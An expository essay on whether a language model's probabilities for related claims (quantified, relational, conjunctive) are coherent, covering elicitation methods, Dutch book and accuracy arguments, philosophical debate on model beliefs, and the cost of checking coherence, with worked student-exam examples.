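# Coherence of a language model's probabilities for quantified and relational claims

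## What it means for a language model to have credences about many related things

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. People now ask such models how likely it is that, for example, a patient has kidney disease, a share price will fall tomorrow, or a student passed an exam. The answer is a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers call such a number a credence when it measures how strongly someone believes a claim. Credences in related claims can conflict, and a set of them is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about the coherence of human judgement since at least the 1930s, when the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected it to betting. Researchers now ask whether language models' credences are coherent.

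Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla have sat an exam. Someone asks a model in three separate conversations how likely it is that each of them passed, and it answers 0.9 each time. In a fourth conversation, it answers 0.6 when asked how likely it is that all three passed. Each figure is plausible by itself, but no probability distribution yields all four, whether or not the three results depend on one another. Someone who could bet at these odds could make a profit no matter who had passed.

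### Names, properties, relations and quantifiers

First-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about individuals, makes the connections between such questions explicit. It has names for individuals, symbols for their properties and the relations between them, and two quantifiers, ∀ for "all" and ∃ for "some".

| What it uses | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A name and a property | Ana passed | Passed(ana) |
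| Two names and a relation | Ana is older than Ben | Older(ana, ben) |
| "All" (a universal claim) | Everyone passed | ∀x Passed(x) |
| "Some" (an existential claim) | Someone passed | ∃x Passed(x) |

The quantifiers range over a domain, the set of individuals under discussion. If the domain is the three students, "everyone passed" means Passed(ana) ∧ Passed(ben) ∧ Passed(carla), where ∧ means "and". Each part is an instance of the universal claim. "Someone passed" joins the same instances with "or". If the domain is every pupil in the country, "everyone passed" is a far stronger claim. Ordinary questions seldom state the domain, so anyone testing a model has to specify it.

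A world here is one logically possible way of making every claim under consideration true or false. If the claims are about which of three students passed, there are eight worlds. "Everyone passed" is true in one of them and "someone passed" in seven. Relations make the number grow quickly. Three students form nine ordered pairs, counting each student paired with themselves, and a relation can hold or fail for each pair, which gives 512 combinations. How many of these are possible depends on what the relation means. Nobody is older than themselves, and if Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then Ana is older than Carla. So if no two students are the same age, only six combinations are possible for "is older than", one for each order of birth. All 512 are possible for "trusts", because its meaning doesn't rule any out.

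When a claim has both quantifiers, their order matters. "Everyone trusts someone" is ∀x∃y Trusts(x, y), and "Someone is trusted by everyone" is ∃y∀x Trusts(x, y). If Ana trusts only Ben, Ben only Carla and Carla only Ana, then everyone trusts someone, but nobody is trusted by all three. The ∃∀ claim does imply the ∀∃ claim, because if everyone trusts the same person, then everyone trusts someone. A coherent set of credences therefore never puts the ∃∀ claim above the ∀∃ claim. The gap can be wide, since 343 of the 512 worlds make the ∀∃ claim true and only 169 make the ∃∀ claim true. English speakers sometimes use "everyone trusts someone" for either claim, so in an experiment a model's answer may concern a different claim from the one the experimenter had in mind.

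### Getting a number out of a model

Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a credence from a model. It covers the question, its wording and the readout, which is the method of getting the number. Four readouts are in common use, and they can give different numbers for the same claim.

One of them uses token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and for any stretch of text a language model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, proposed turning these into credences by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability of assent with the probability of dissent. Assent in full would include "sure", "indeed" and longer phrases. The usual shortcut keeps only two words:

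credence in p = P(yes | question) / [P(yes | question) + P(no | question)]

If "yes" has probability 0.54 after the question about Ana, "no" has 0.06, and everything else has the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9.

The formula discards that 0.40. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same formula and reject it for this reason. They argue that nonsense continuations can be ignored, but that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, and nobody has a principled way of combining a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers so that they can check afterwards whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a fair reason for the definition, but the discarded share can still matter. A model might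 well hedge more about all three students than about Ana alone, and the formula would then use very different fractions of the total probability for two logically related claims.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to treating token probabilities as credences at all. Their example is a coin biased towards heads. Someone who wants to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should say "heads" every time. So a model trained to give good answers ought to put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if it contains a good estimate of the chance of heads, say 0.7. An untuned model, which just continues text, has a different problem because its probabilities reflect what people write down. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

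Wagner and Abend prefer to ask the model for a probability and read the number it writes. The accurate answer to that question is the probability itself, so accuracy no longer pushes the number towards 0 or 1. This method also works on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. For example, the share of claims that turn out true among those a model puts at 80% may not be close to 80%. They regard this as a fault in current models that further training can fix.

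A third approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, the frequency readout gives about 0.95. Keeling and Street point out that the result depends heavily on settings the user controls. One is temperature, a number T by which the software divides the network's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T.

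Changing the sampling temperature can make a model's answers incoherent. Suppose one of the three students must be the oldest, and a model, asked about each in turn, gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 and "no" 2/3. The three credences add up to 1, as they should. At half the temperature, the odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4, so the probability of "yes" falls to 1/5 for each student and the total falls to 0.6, even though the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, without cutting off improbable tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies of the model's answers should track a credence.

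The last readout uses the network's internal activations instead of its answer. Researchers train a probe, which is a small separate classifier, to predict from these activations whether the sentence the network is processing is true. The probe's output can serve as a credence. Probes do better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth, but this does not establish that the model uses that information the way a believer would.

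### A distribution over text is not a distribution over worlds

A language model can be incoherent even though it is by definition a probability distribution. In the standard definition, given in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), a language model assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability that a string starts with the prompt followed by the continuation, divided by the probability that it starts with the prompt. These probabilities satisfy all the axioms of probability.

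A language model's probabilities for strings obey the probability axioms. "Did Ana pass? Yes" and "Did everyone pass? Yes" are different strings, and neither is the beginning of the other. The axioms require the probabilities of all continuations of the question about Ana to sum to 1, and likewise for the question about everyone. But they don't constrain how the probability of "yes" after one question compares with the probability of "yes" after the other.

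A valid probability distribution over strings can yield incoherent credences, as the example of the students shows. Suppose a string begins with each of the four questions with probability 1/4. "Yes" follows with probability 0.9 after each of the questions about Ana, Ben and Carla and with probability 0.6 after the question about all three, and "no" follows otherwise. This is a valid distribution over eight strings, but applying the yes/no formula to it gives the incoherent credences. The same construction works for any list of questions and any probabilities assigned to them.

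Training should supply some of the connection that the definition lacks, because most writers try not to contradict themselves. But *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a simple case in which a model that learns its training text perfectly still has conflicting credences. Half the writers in the text assert a claim and half deny it. Each writer is consistent, but 70% of what the asserters write is formal, while 70% of what the deniers write is casual. A model that has learned this text exactly has a credence of 0.7 in the claim when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual.

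The model has made no error of reasoning about the text, where style is evidence about who is writing. But a user who phrases a question formally gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. The training loss, which training minimises, scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the answers that one claim receives in two contexts, so Dragonevskiy concludes that neither more data nor a bigger network would close the gap. Dividing authors into two camps is an idealisation. Within a single style, the model's credences are a weighted average of those of coherent authors. An average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so coherent text does push the model towards coherent answers until the wording changes.

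### Whether the numbers are beliefs

So far "credence" has meant the output of a procedure. It is disputed whether the word also applies to language models in its usual sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationists" for those who accept at least some talk of mental states in language models, and "deflationists" for the sceptics.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norm of coherence applies to a language model depends on how the model was trained. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while imagining something false is not a mistake. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are instead judged by how well they help predict it. If a false picture of the world improved prediction, those states would still be working correctly. On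 this view, such a model has no beliefs, so the norm of coherence does not apply to it.

Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the network towards answers that earn high ratings. If the ratings reward truthfulness, then on this view the internal states acquire truth as part of their function and may count as beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truthfulness, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, might have the same effect. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The argument about untuned models resembles that inference but isn't quite the same, because Hofweber and colleagues allow that a purely predictive model might contain a rich and even accurate picture of the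 world, and deny only that the picture's function is to be accurate.

If a language model's credences are meant to be accurate, an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998 gives a reason to make them coherent. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. We can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A model with a credence of 0.6 that Ana passed and 0.6 that she did not then has an inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not she passed. Changing both credences to 0.5 lowers it to 0.50 in either case.

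The step from training to function is weak, and Hofweber and colleagues recognize much of the difficulty. Raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be true. Earlier training on text full of contradictions also still affects a tuned model, so an incoherent pair of answers could be a lapse of rationality or an accurate reflection of that text. They think researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by training models from scratch on text of known consistency.

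Keeling and Street ask a more basic question, whether language models have credences at all. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, as a description of states that help explain behaviour. They find it plausible that such states exist, but the evidence does not establish it. A model's spatial reasoning, for example, might come from credences about its surroundings or from statistical patterns in language that produce the same behaviour. Most seriously, they argue that even if the credences exist, the usual readouts may not measure them. A stated figure is one draw from a random process, and rewording the question changes the yes/no ratio.

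A language model's answers can vary randomly and still reflect one underlying degree of belief. Thermometers are noisy too, and the remedy is to take several readings and see if one temperature explains them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) took a similar approach. It used 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The study then tested whether a single inferred degree of belief per case could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models it could, and the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over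 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate.

This suggests that the probability a model states is a decent measure of its credence, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the model has beliefs. The results also don't show whether a model's credences about different things are coherent, because all 16 prompts in a case concerned the same unknown, such as whether a particular patient has the disease. A model could base all its answers about Ana on one stable probability and all its answers about the whole class on another, and the two could still be inconsistent.

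Incoherent answers could mean that a model has no credences or that its credences are defective, depending on how credences are defined. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that coherence is one condition for attributing beliefs, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. On that approach, badly incoherent answers are evidence against the model having credences. Hofweber and colleagues treat agreement between p and not-p as a norm that credences may violate, so the same answers would show that the model has defective credences. Their approach is better suited to measurement, because researchers can ask how large the violation is.

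### If the numbers are only outputs

Some sceptics go further than denying that models have beliefs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires a kind of intention that models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that answers "yes" is not assenting to anything.

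People will still act on the probability a model gives to "yes". One clerk at a school asks whether all three students passed, reads 0.6 and books a room for a resit. A colleague asks about each student separately, sees 0.9 three times and decides that a room isn't worth the money. The two have made opposite plans using the same model, and neither can detect the inconsistency from the answers they received.

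In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, "which may or may not correspond to 'true' model beliefs". They put each question in a separate session because questions from different users arrive that way. They worry that users assume a model's forecasts all derive from one coherent picture of the world. Keeling and Street describe a similarly practical attitude among engineers, who need only that a model's numbers have useful properties. They doubt that most researchers mean this by "confidence", but the usefulness of the numbers is still a good reason to want coherence, and it doesn't depend on a theory of mind.

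A model's credences can be coherent without being useful to the user. For example, a model that assigned probability 1 to each of three students passing, and probability 1 to all three passing, would be coherent, but it would not help Ben, one of the three, if he had failed.

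## What coherence requires of a finite set of claims

A finite set of credences is coherent exactly when nobody can make a sure profit by betting at the odds they imply. De Finetti published this result in the 1930s. Its proof is geometric and also provides a test for any finite list of credences, if the tester knows the logical relations between the claims.

### Coherent credences as mixtures of worlds

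The claims "Ana passed" and "Ana and Ben both passed" have three possible combinations of truth values: both are false, only the first is true, or both are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, these are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) on a graph. A probability distribution gives the points weights that add up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the points where it is true, so the pair of probabilities is a weighted average of the three points. These averages fill the triangle whose corners are the three points. Credences of 0.9 and 0.6 lie inside it, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but credences of 0.5 and 0.6 lie outside because they make "both passed" more likely than "Ana passed".

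With n claims, each world is a list of n zeros and ones, and the credences are coherent if and only if they are a weighted average of those lists. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* and credit it to de Finetti. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, work out the shape of the set of coherent credences for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". Four kinds of day are possible, so the shape is a tetrahedron with a corner for each, and each of its four faces corresponds to one inequality. The three credences are coherent if and only if the credence in "warm and rainy" is at least 0, no greater than the credence in "warm", no greater than the credence in "rainy", and at least the sum of those two credences minus 1.

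The link to betting comes from the payoffs. A bet on a claim at credence p costs p and pays v, the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The buyer gains v − p, and the seller gains p − v. Someone who buys b bets gains b(v − p), where a negative b means selling. The total gain from bets on several claims is the sum of the gains on each claim.

If the credences lie outside the set of mixtures, a flat surface (a line for two claims, a plane for three) fits between them and the set, because the set has no dents or holes. The direction at right angles to this surface, pointing towards the worlds, has one coordinate for each claim. A bettor who uses these coordinates as stakes gains in every world, because every world lies further in that direction than the credences do. For credences of 0.5 in "Ana passed" and 0.6 in "both passed", the direction (1, −1) works.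 The bettor buys a bet on the first claim for 0.5, sells one on the second for 0.6 and keeps the difference of 0.1. If both students passed, the two payouts cancel, and if Ana failed, neither bet pays out. If only Ana passed, the bettor collects another 1.

If the credences are a mixture of worlds, no such bets exist. The bettor's average gain over the worlds, weighted as in the mixture, is zero because the average of v for each claim is its credence p, so the gains cannot all be positive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this half of the theorem in 1955. Without it, coherent credences might lead to sure losses too.

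Whether a set of credences counts as coherent depends on which possible worlds the tester lists. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that if b has property F, then something has F. Propositional logic ignores quantifiers, so it treats "Ana passed" and "someone passed" as unrelated. A tester who relied on it would include a world where Ana passed and nobody did, and would accept a credence of 0.9 that Ana passed alongside a credence of 0.2 that someone passed. The meanings of ordinary words rule out further worlds, such as one in which something is both red and green all over.

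### Measuring the size of a conflict

The theorem sorts credences into coherent and incoherent, but a credence that is off by 0.001 hardly matters and one that is off by 0.3 does. Andrews and Sarkar measure the difference by the guaranteed profit, the most that a bettor can be sure to win per unit staked:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [ min over worlds w of Σᵢ bᵢ(vᵢ(w) − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

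Here pᵢ is the credence in claim i and vᵢ(w) is its truth value in world w. The bettor chooses stakes to maximise the gain in the least favourable world. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could increase any sure profit indefinitely by betting more. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The solution gives the largest number t such that some permitted set of stakes gains at least t in every world. Standard software solves this quickly once it has the list of worlds.

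The guaranteed profit also measures the distance from coherence, because it equals the smallest d for which changing each credence by at most d can make the whole set coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove this by treating the problem as a game between the bettor and an opponent who chooses the world. Letting the opponent choose a mixture of worlds doesn't change the guaranteed profit, because the bettor's average profit over a mixture is never lower than the profit in its worst world. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed profit is also the same if the opponent moves first. Once the bettor knows the mixture, the best plan is to stake everything on the claim whose credence differs most from its probability in that mixture, and the gain is that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the mixture that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and that smallest value is d.

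Adding a claim to the set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new claim. A guaranteed profit of zero therefore shows only that the probabilities for the claims in the set are coherent.

### "All" and "some" over a known domain

If the domain is known and finite and everyone in it has a name, a universal claim is the conjunction of its instances and an existential claim is their disjunction. Bacchus (1988), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, states the most basic consequence, which is that a universal claim is at most as probable as each of its instances and an existential claim is at least as probable as each. For example, Ana passed in every world in which everyone passed, so the probability that she passed includes the probability of all those worlds.

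The lower bound on a universal claim comes from the ways it can fail. Call one minus the credence in an instance the doubt about that instance. "Everyone passed" is false only if at least one student failed, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual doubts. It equals the sum if no two students can fail together, and otherwise it is smaller because the sum counts some worlds more than once. For instances with credences p₁ to pₙ, this gives:

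1 − Σᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all) ≤ smallest pᵢ

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is 0. By the same reasoning, the probability of an existential claim must be at least that of its most likely instance and at most the sum of its instances' probabilities, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

The model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three claims: that Ana passed, that Ben passed and that Carla passed. Their probabilities of failing add up to 0.3, so the probability that all three passed must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. It is 0.9 if the three always pass or fail together, and 0.7 if at most one of them can fail. Independent results would give 0.729, but coherence doesn't require independence. The model's answer of 0.6 for "all three passed" is too low to be coherent with the other three answers, although any three of the four answers are coherent on their own.

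A bettor can profit from this by buying "all three passed" once for 0.6 and selling a bet on each student for 0.9. The sales bring in 2.7, which leaves 2.1 after the purchase. If all three passed, the bettor pays out 3, collects 1 and keeps 0.1. If two passed, the bettor pays out 2, collects nothing and keeps 0.1. The profit rises to 1.1 if only one passed and 2.1 if nobody did. The four bets have a total stake of 4, so the guaranteed profit is 0.025 per unit staked.

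The set becomes coherent if the credence that each student passed drops by 0.025 to 0.875 and the credence that all three passed rises by 0.025 to 0.625. The doubts about the three students then add up to 0.375, and 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. This repair and the bets both give 0.025, so no bettor can guarantee more than that and no smaller adjustment would make the set coherent.

The bounds become less informative as the domain grows. Ten students at 0.9 have doubts that add up to 1, so every credence from 0 to 0.9 in "all ten passed" is coherent. The size of the set also affects how the guaranteed profit should be read. A credence in "all" that is 0.1 below its lower bound yields 0.1/(n + 1) with n students, because the bettor has to bet on every instance. That is 0.025 for three students but only about 0.003 for thirty. A credence that is 0.1 above its upper bound yields 0.05 in a class of any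 size, since the bettor only has to sell "all" and buy the least likely instance. Comparing guaranteed profits between sets of different sizes can therefore mislead. (For an unlimited domain, the sum of doubts has infinitely many terms and coherence raises further questions.)

An existential claim can be far more probable than any of its instances. Bacchus overlooks this when he considers a system that interprets "birds fly" as a rule: for each named individual, the probability that it flies, given that it is a bird, is close to 1. A second rule makes penguins almost certain not to fly, and all penguins are birds. He shows that no individual's probability of being a penguin can then be much above 0.5, and wrongly concludes that the same limit applies to "there is a penguin". Suppose there are a hundred birds, exactly one is a penguin, nobody knows which, and only the penguin can't fly. Each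 bird has a probability of 0.01 of being the penguin and 0.99 of flying, so both rules hold, yet it is certain that there is a penguin.

One bird that probably can't fly is enough to make "all birds fly" improbable, so a high credence in that claim is different from believing that more than 90% of birds fly. A model that interprets "all the students" as "nearly all" may therefore appear incoherent only because it is assigning probabilities to a different claim.

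Claims with two quantifiers expand in the same way. Over the three students, "everyone trusts someone" is a conjunction of three parts, one for each student, and each part is a disjunction of three instances. If a model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of "Ana trusts Ana", "Ana trusts Ben" and "Ana trusts Carla", then coherence requires it to give at most 0.3 to "Ana trusts someone", and so at most 0.3 to "everyone trusts someone", whatever its other six probabilities are. If instead, for each student, the model gives 0.9 to the claim that the student trusts a particular classmate, then it must give at least 0.7 to "everyone trusts someone".

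### Does a sure loss make credences irrational?

The theorem is undisputed, but the Dutch book argument also needs a premise about betting to conclude that incoherent credences are irrational. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides this premise into two parts. The first is that someone with a credence of p in a claim ought to pay pS for a bet that pays S if the claim is true. The second, which philosophers call the package principle, is that someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the two together.

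The package principle is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. He might risk 2 dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk. De Finetti's answer was to keep the stakes small, although his contemporary Frank Ramsey had already observed that people may not bother with trifles. Another answer is to make the bets in units of utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person, but this still assumes that the utilities of separate bets add up. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt defends the argument but doesn't try to show that everyone must accept its conclusion. He considers additivity a reasonable assumption for the argument's purpose, which is to identify people who value the same option in two different ways.

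The objection limits what a Dutch book proves about rationality, but the guaranteed profit still measures incoherence. The profit of 0.025 in the student case equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of credences, and that distance doesn't depend on whether anyone would accept the four bets together.

Critics also point out that an incoherent agent can decline to bet. An agent who does bet might never meet a clever opponent, or might meet one who takes the losing side, a case the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Any set of bets that guarantees a loss guarantees a gain when the two sides are swapped, so the possibility of a sure loss can't by itself show that incoherence is irrational.

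The usual reply, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the loss is a symptom of conflicting judgements. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes de Finetti's result as showing that an agent with incoherent credences must judge each of certain gambles fair, although together they are sure to leave the agent worse off. An agent who refuses every bet still has these conflicting judgements. The encyclopedia accepts a version of this reply, provided that the agent's credences guide how it values its options. The people who use a language model's answers value things, even if a model that only answers questions may not.

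The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a more technical problem with the first part of the premise. A bet is fair if its expected gain is zero, and calculating that gain requires both a credence that the claim is true and a credence that it is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Ana passed and 0.6 that she didn't. At a price of 0.6, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12, so the price is too high by the model's own credences. The fair price for each claim is 0.5, and those prices allow no Dutch book. Taking p as the fair price therefore assumes that the two credences add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive all the rules of probability from betting. It has less force when a measure defines the model's stated probabilities as prices, as Andrews and Sarkar's does.

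### The argument from accuracy

Joyce's argument from accuracy doesn't mention bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), arguments like Joyce's are based on how well credences represent the world, whereas Dutch book arguments are based on the choices that credences lead to. The accuracy arguments use one principle from decision theory, that it is irrational to choose an option when another is better in every possible world.

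The sum of squared differences, used earlier to measure inaccuracy, is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower Brier score in every world. Joyce later turned this result into an argument about rational belief.

The proof uses the same geometry as the betting theorem, because the Brier score is the squared distance between the credences and the world. Let g be the coherent point nearest to the incoherent credences p. The angle at g between the direction to p and the direction to any world is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from g towards that world would reach a coherent point closer to p. The squared distance from p to the world is therefore at least the squared distance from g to the world plus the squared distance from p to g, so g has a lower penalty than p in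 every world.

For the three students, the nearest coherent point is the one that the linear program found.

| Students who passed | Bettor's profit from the four bets | Penalty with 0.9 for each and 0.6 for all | Penalty with 0.875 for each and 0.625 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.1875 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.99 | 1.9375 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.79 | 2.6875 |

The improvement in every row is 0.05 times the bettor's profit, minus 0.0025, because the correction raises the credence for the bet that the bettor bought and lowers the credences for the bets that the bettor sold. The gain is small if two or three students passed. Under the rule of avoiding options that are worse in every world, any improvement counts, however slight, so the argument shows that incoherent credences can be improved on in every world, but not that the improvement is large.

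This argument depends on how credences are scored. Suppose exactly one of the three students is the oldest, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between credence and truth value, without squaring. Credences of 1/3 for each student are coherent and have a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of 0 for each are incoherent, but they score better whoever is the oldest, because their penalty is always 1.

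The standard reply is to require a proper score, which means that someone with a credence of p expects the lowest penalty by reporting p. Predd and colleagues show that the unsquared penalty fails this test. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. With the squared penalty, they expect 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65.

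Predd and colleagues then prove the general theorem for any continuous proper score that adds up penalties claim by claim. For each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a lower penalty in every world. No other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every world. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result for incoherent credences holds under much weaker conditions than requiring the score to add up penalties.

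A critic can object that the definition of a proper score already assumes coherence about a claim and its negation, because it calculates the expected penalty using p as the probability that the claim is true and 1 − p as the probability that it is false. Some philosophers have tried to justify the score on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes Joyce's original conditions on measures of inaccuracy and two later proposals that single out the Brier score. It is debatable whether those conditions are neutral. The dispute matters less to someone who already uses the Brier score to grade a model's forecasts, since they have accepted it for other reasons.

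Even among proper scores, the choice of score affects how to repair an incoherent set. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Ana passed and 0.3 that she failed. The nearest coherent pair under the Brier score is 0.8 and 0.2. Hess and Levine's formula for the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily, gives about 0.82 and 0.18. If Ana failed, this second pair has a worse Brier score than the incoherent original. The original credences are defective under both scores, but a repair that is certain to improve one score can worsen the other.

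### The cost of checking

A laptop can check four claims about three students instantly, but the list of worlds soon becomes too long to handle as students are added. A two-place relation over n individuals has 2 to the power n² worlds, which is 512 for three students, 33,554,432 for five, and more than 10³⁰ for ten.

A tester doesn't need to distinguish all these worlds, because worlds that agree on every claim in the test can share one entry. A test of ten claims therefore needs at most 1,024 entries, however many people the claims are about. But finding out which of the 1,024 combinations of true and false are possible is itself a hard problem.

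Deciding whether a finite set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, even without quantifiers. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Coherence is in NP because a point inside a shape in n dimensions is a mixture of at most n + 1 of its corners, so n + 1 worlds and their weights are enough to prove that n credences are coherent. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP reduces to this one. This holds because coherence includes the satisfiability problem, the first that researchers proved NP-complete, which asks whether some world makes every formula on a list true. Such a world exists exactly when a credence of 1 in each formula is coherent. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems without its running time growing exponentially in the worst cases.

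Recognising a Dutch book can be as hard as finding one. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *dutch books and decision theory an introduction* gives the example of n bets that each cost 1 and pay n + 1, where each bet is on a conjunction of three simple claims or their negations. The set costs n, so it makes a profit whenever at least one bet wins. The profit is certain only if at least one of the conjunctions is true in every possible world, and checking that is another form of the satisfiability problem.

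These are worst cases, and many practical sets of questions are much easier. Software can start with a few worlds, find the bets that do best in them, then search for a world in which those bets do badly. It adds that world and repeats until the search finds no new world. This often avoids listing most of the worlds, although each search can still be hard.

Coherence may not be a fair standard, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is less than fully confident in Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know that it has been proved. Their doubt is incoherent but reasonable given their evidence.

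### What coherence leaves open

Coherence seldom limits a credence to a single value. If a model's credence that each of the three students passed is 0.9, its credence that all three passed can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Choosing a value in that range requires information about whether the students' results depend on one another.

Coherent credences can also be entirely wrong, like those of the model that was certain all three students had passed. If a model assigns probability 1 to every claim that is true in a single possible world and 0 to every claim that is false in it, its credences are coherent whatever the questions are.

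Neither coherence nor calibration implies the other. A model that gives every student in a school a 0.9 probability of passing can be coherent, but it is badly calibrated if half of them fail. For the other direction, suppose half the students in a school are strong and 80% of them pass, while the other half are weak and 20% of them pass. A model gives every student a 0.5 probability of passing, which matches the overall pass rate. It gives strong students a 0.2 probability of failing and weak students a 0.8 probability, which matches the rates in the two groups. The model is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but its probabilities that a weak student passes and that the same student fails add up to 1.3.

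Finally, de Finetti's theorem concerns credences held at one time, so it doesn't require a model to respond sensibly to evidence. If a user mentions that Carla walked out of the exam after ten minutes, a model that keeps giving 0.9 to each student and 0.75 to all three is still coherent.

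## Why checks on pairs and triples can miss incoherent relations

Testing many credences together can take too long, so a tester may check a few at a time, such as a claim and its negation or the three comparisons among three people. If one check fails, the whole set is incoherent, but the set may be incoherent even if every check passes. For "is older than", passing the checks on every group of three people is enough to establish coherence among five people, but not among six.

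### How the meaning of a relation limits credences

The meaning of a relation rules out some worlds, which can narrow the range of coherent credences. "Is married to" is symmetric (if Ana is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ana), so a coherent model has the same credence in both claims. Symmetry and the fact that nobody is married to themselves reduce the 512 worlds for three people to eight, one for each combination of the three possible couples. If nobody can have two spouses, only four worlds remain, with one couple or none, so the credences in the three couples can add up to at most 1.

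A one-to-one relation between two groups also leaves few possible worlds. Three students can sit at three desks, one at each, in only six ways. The credences must add up to 1 across the desks for each student and across the students for each desk. Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946 that these conditions are sufficient for coherence, for any number of students and desks. A tester who has a credence for every student at every desk can therefore put the credences in a table and check their coherence by adding up each row and column.

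No such short test is known for an ordering. Let "a before b" mean that a is older than b, and suppose that no two people are the same age. The credences in "a before b" and "b before a" must then add up to 1. "Is older than" is also transitive, so if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. The claims "a before b", "b before c" and "c before a" form a circle, and at most two of them are true in any world. A coherent set of credences is an average over worlds, which gives the triple inequality:

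P(a before b) + P(b before c) + P(c before a) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the circle in the opposite direction. Each credence in that direction is 1 minus the matching credence in the first circle, so the first sum must also be at least 1.

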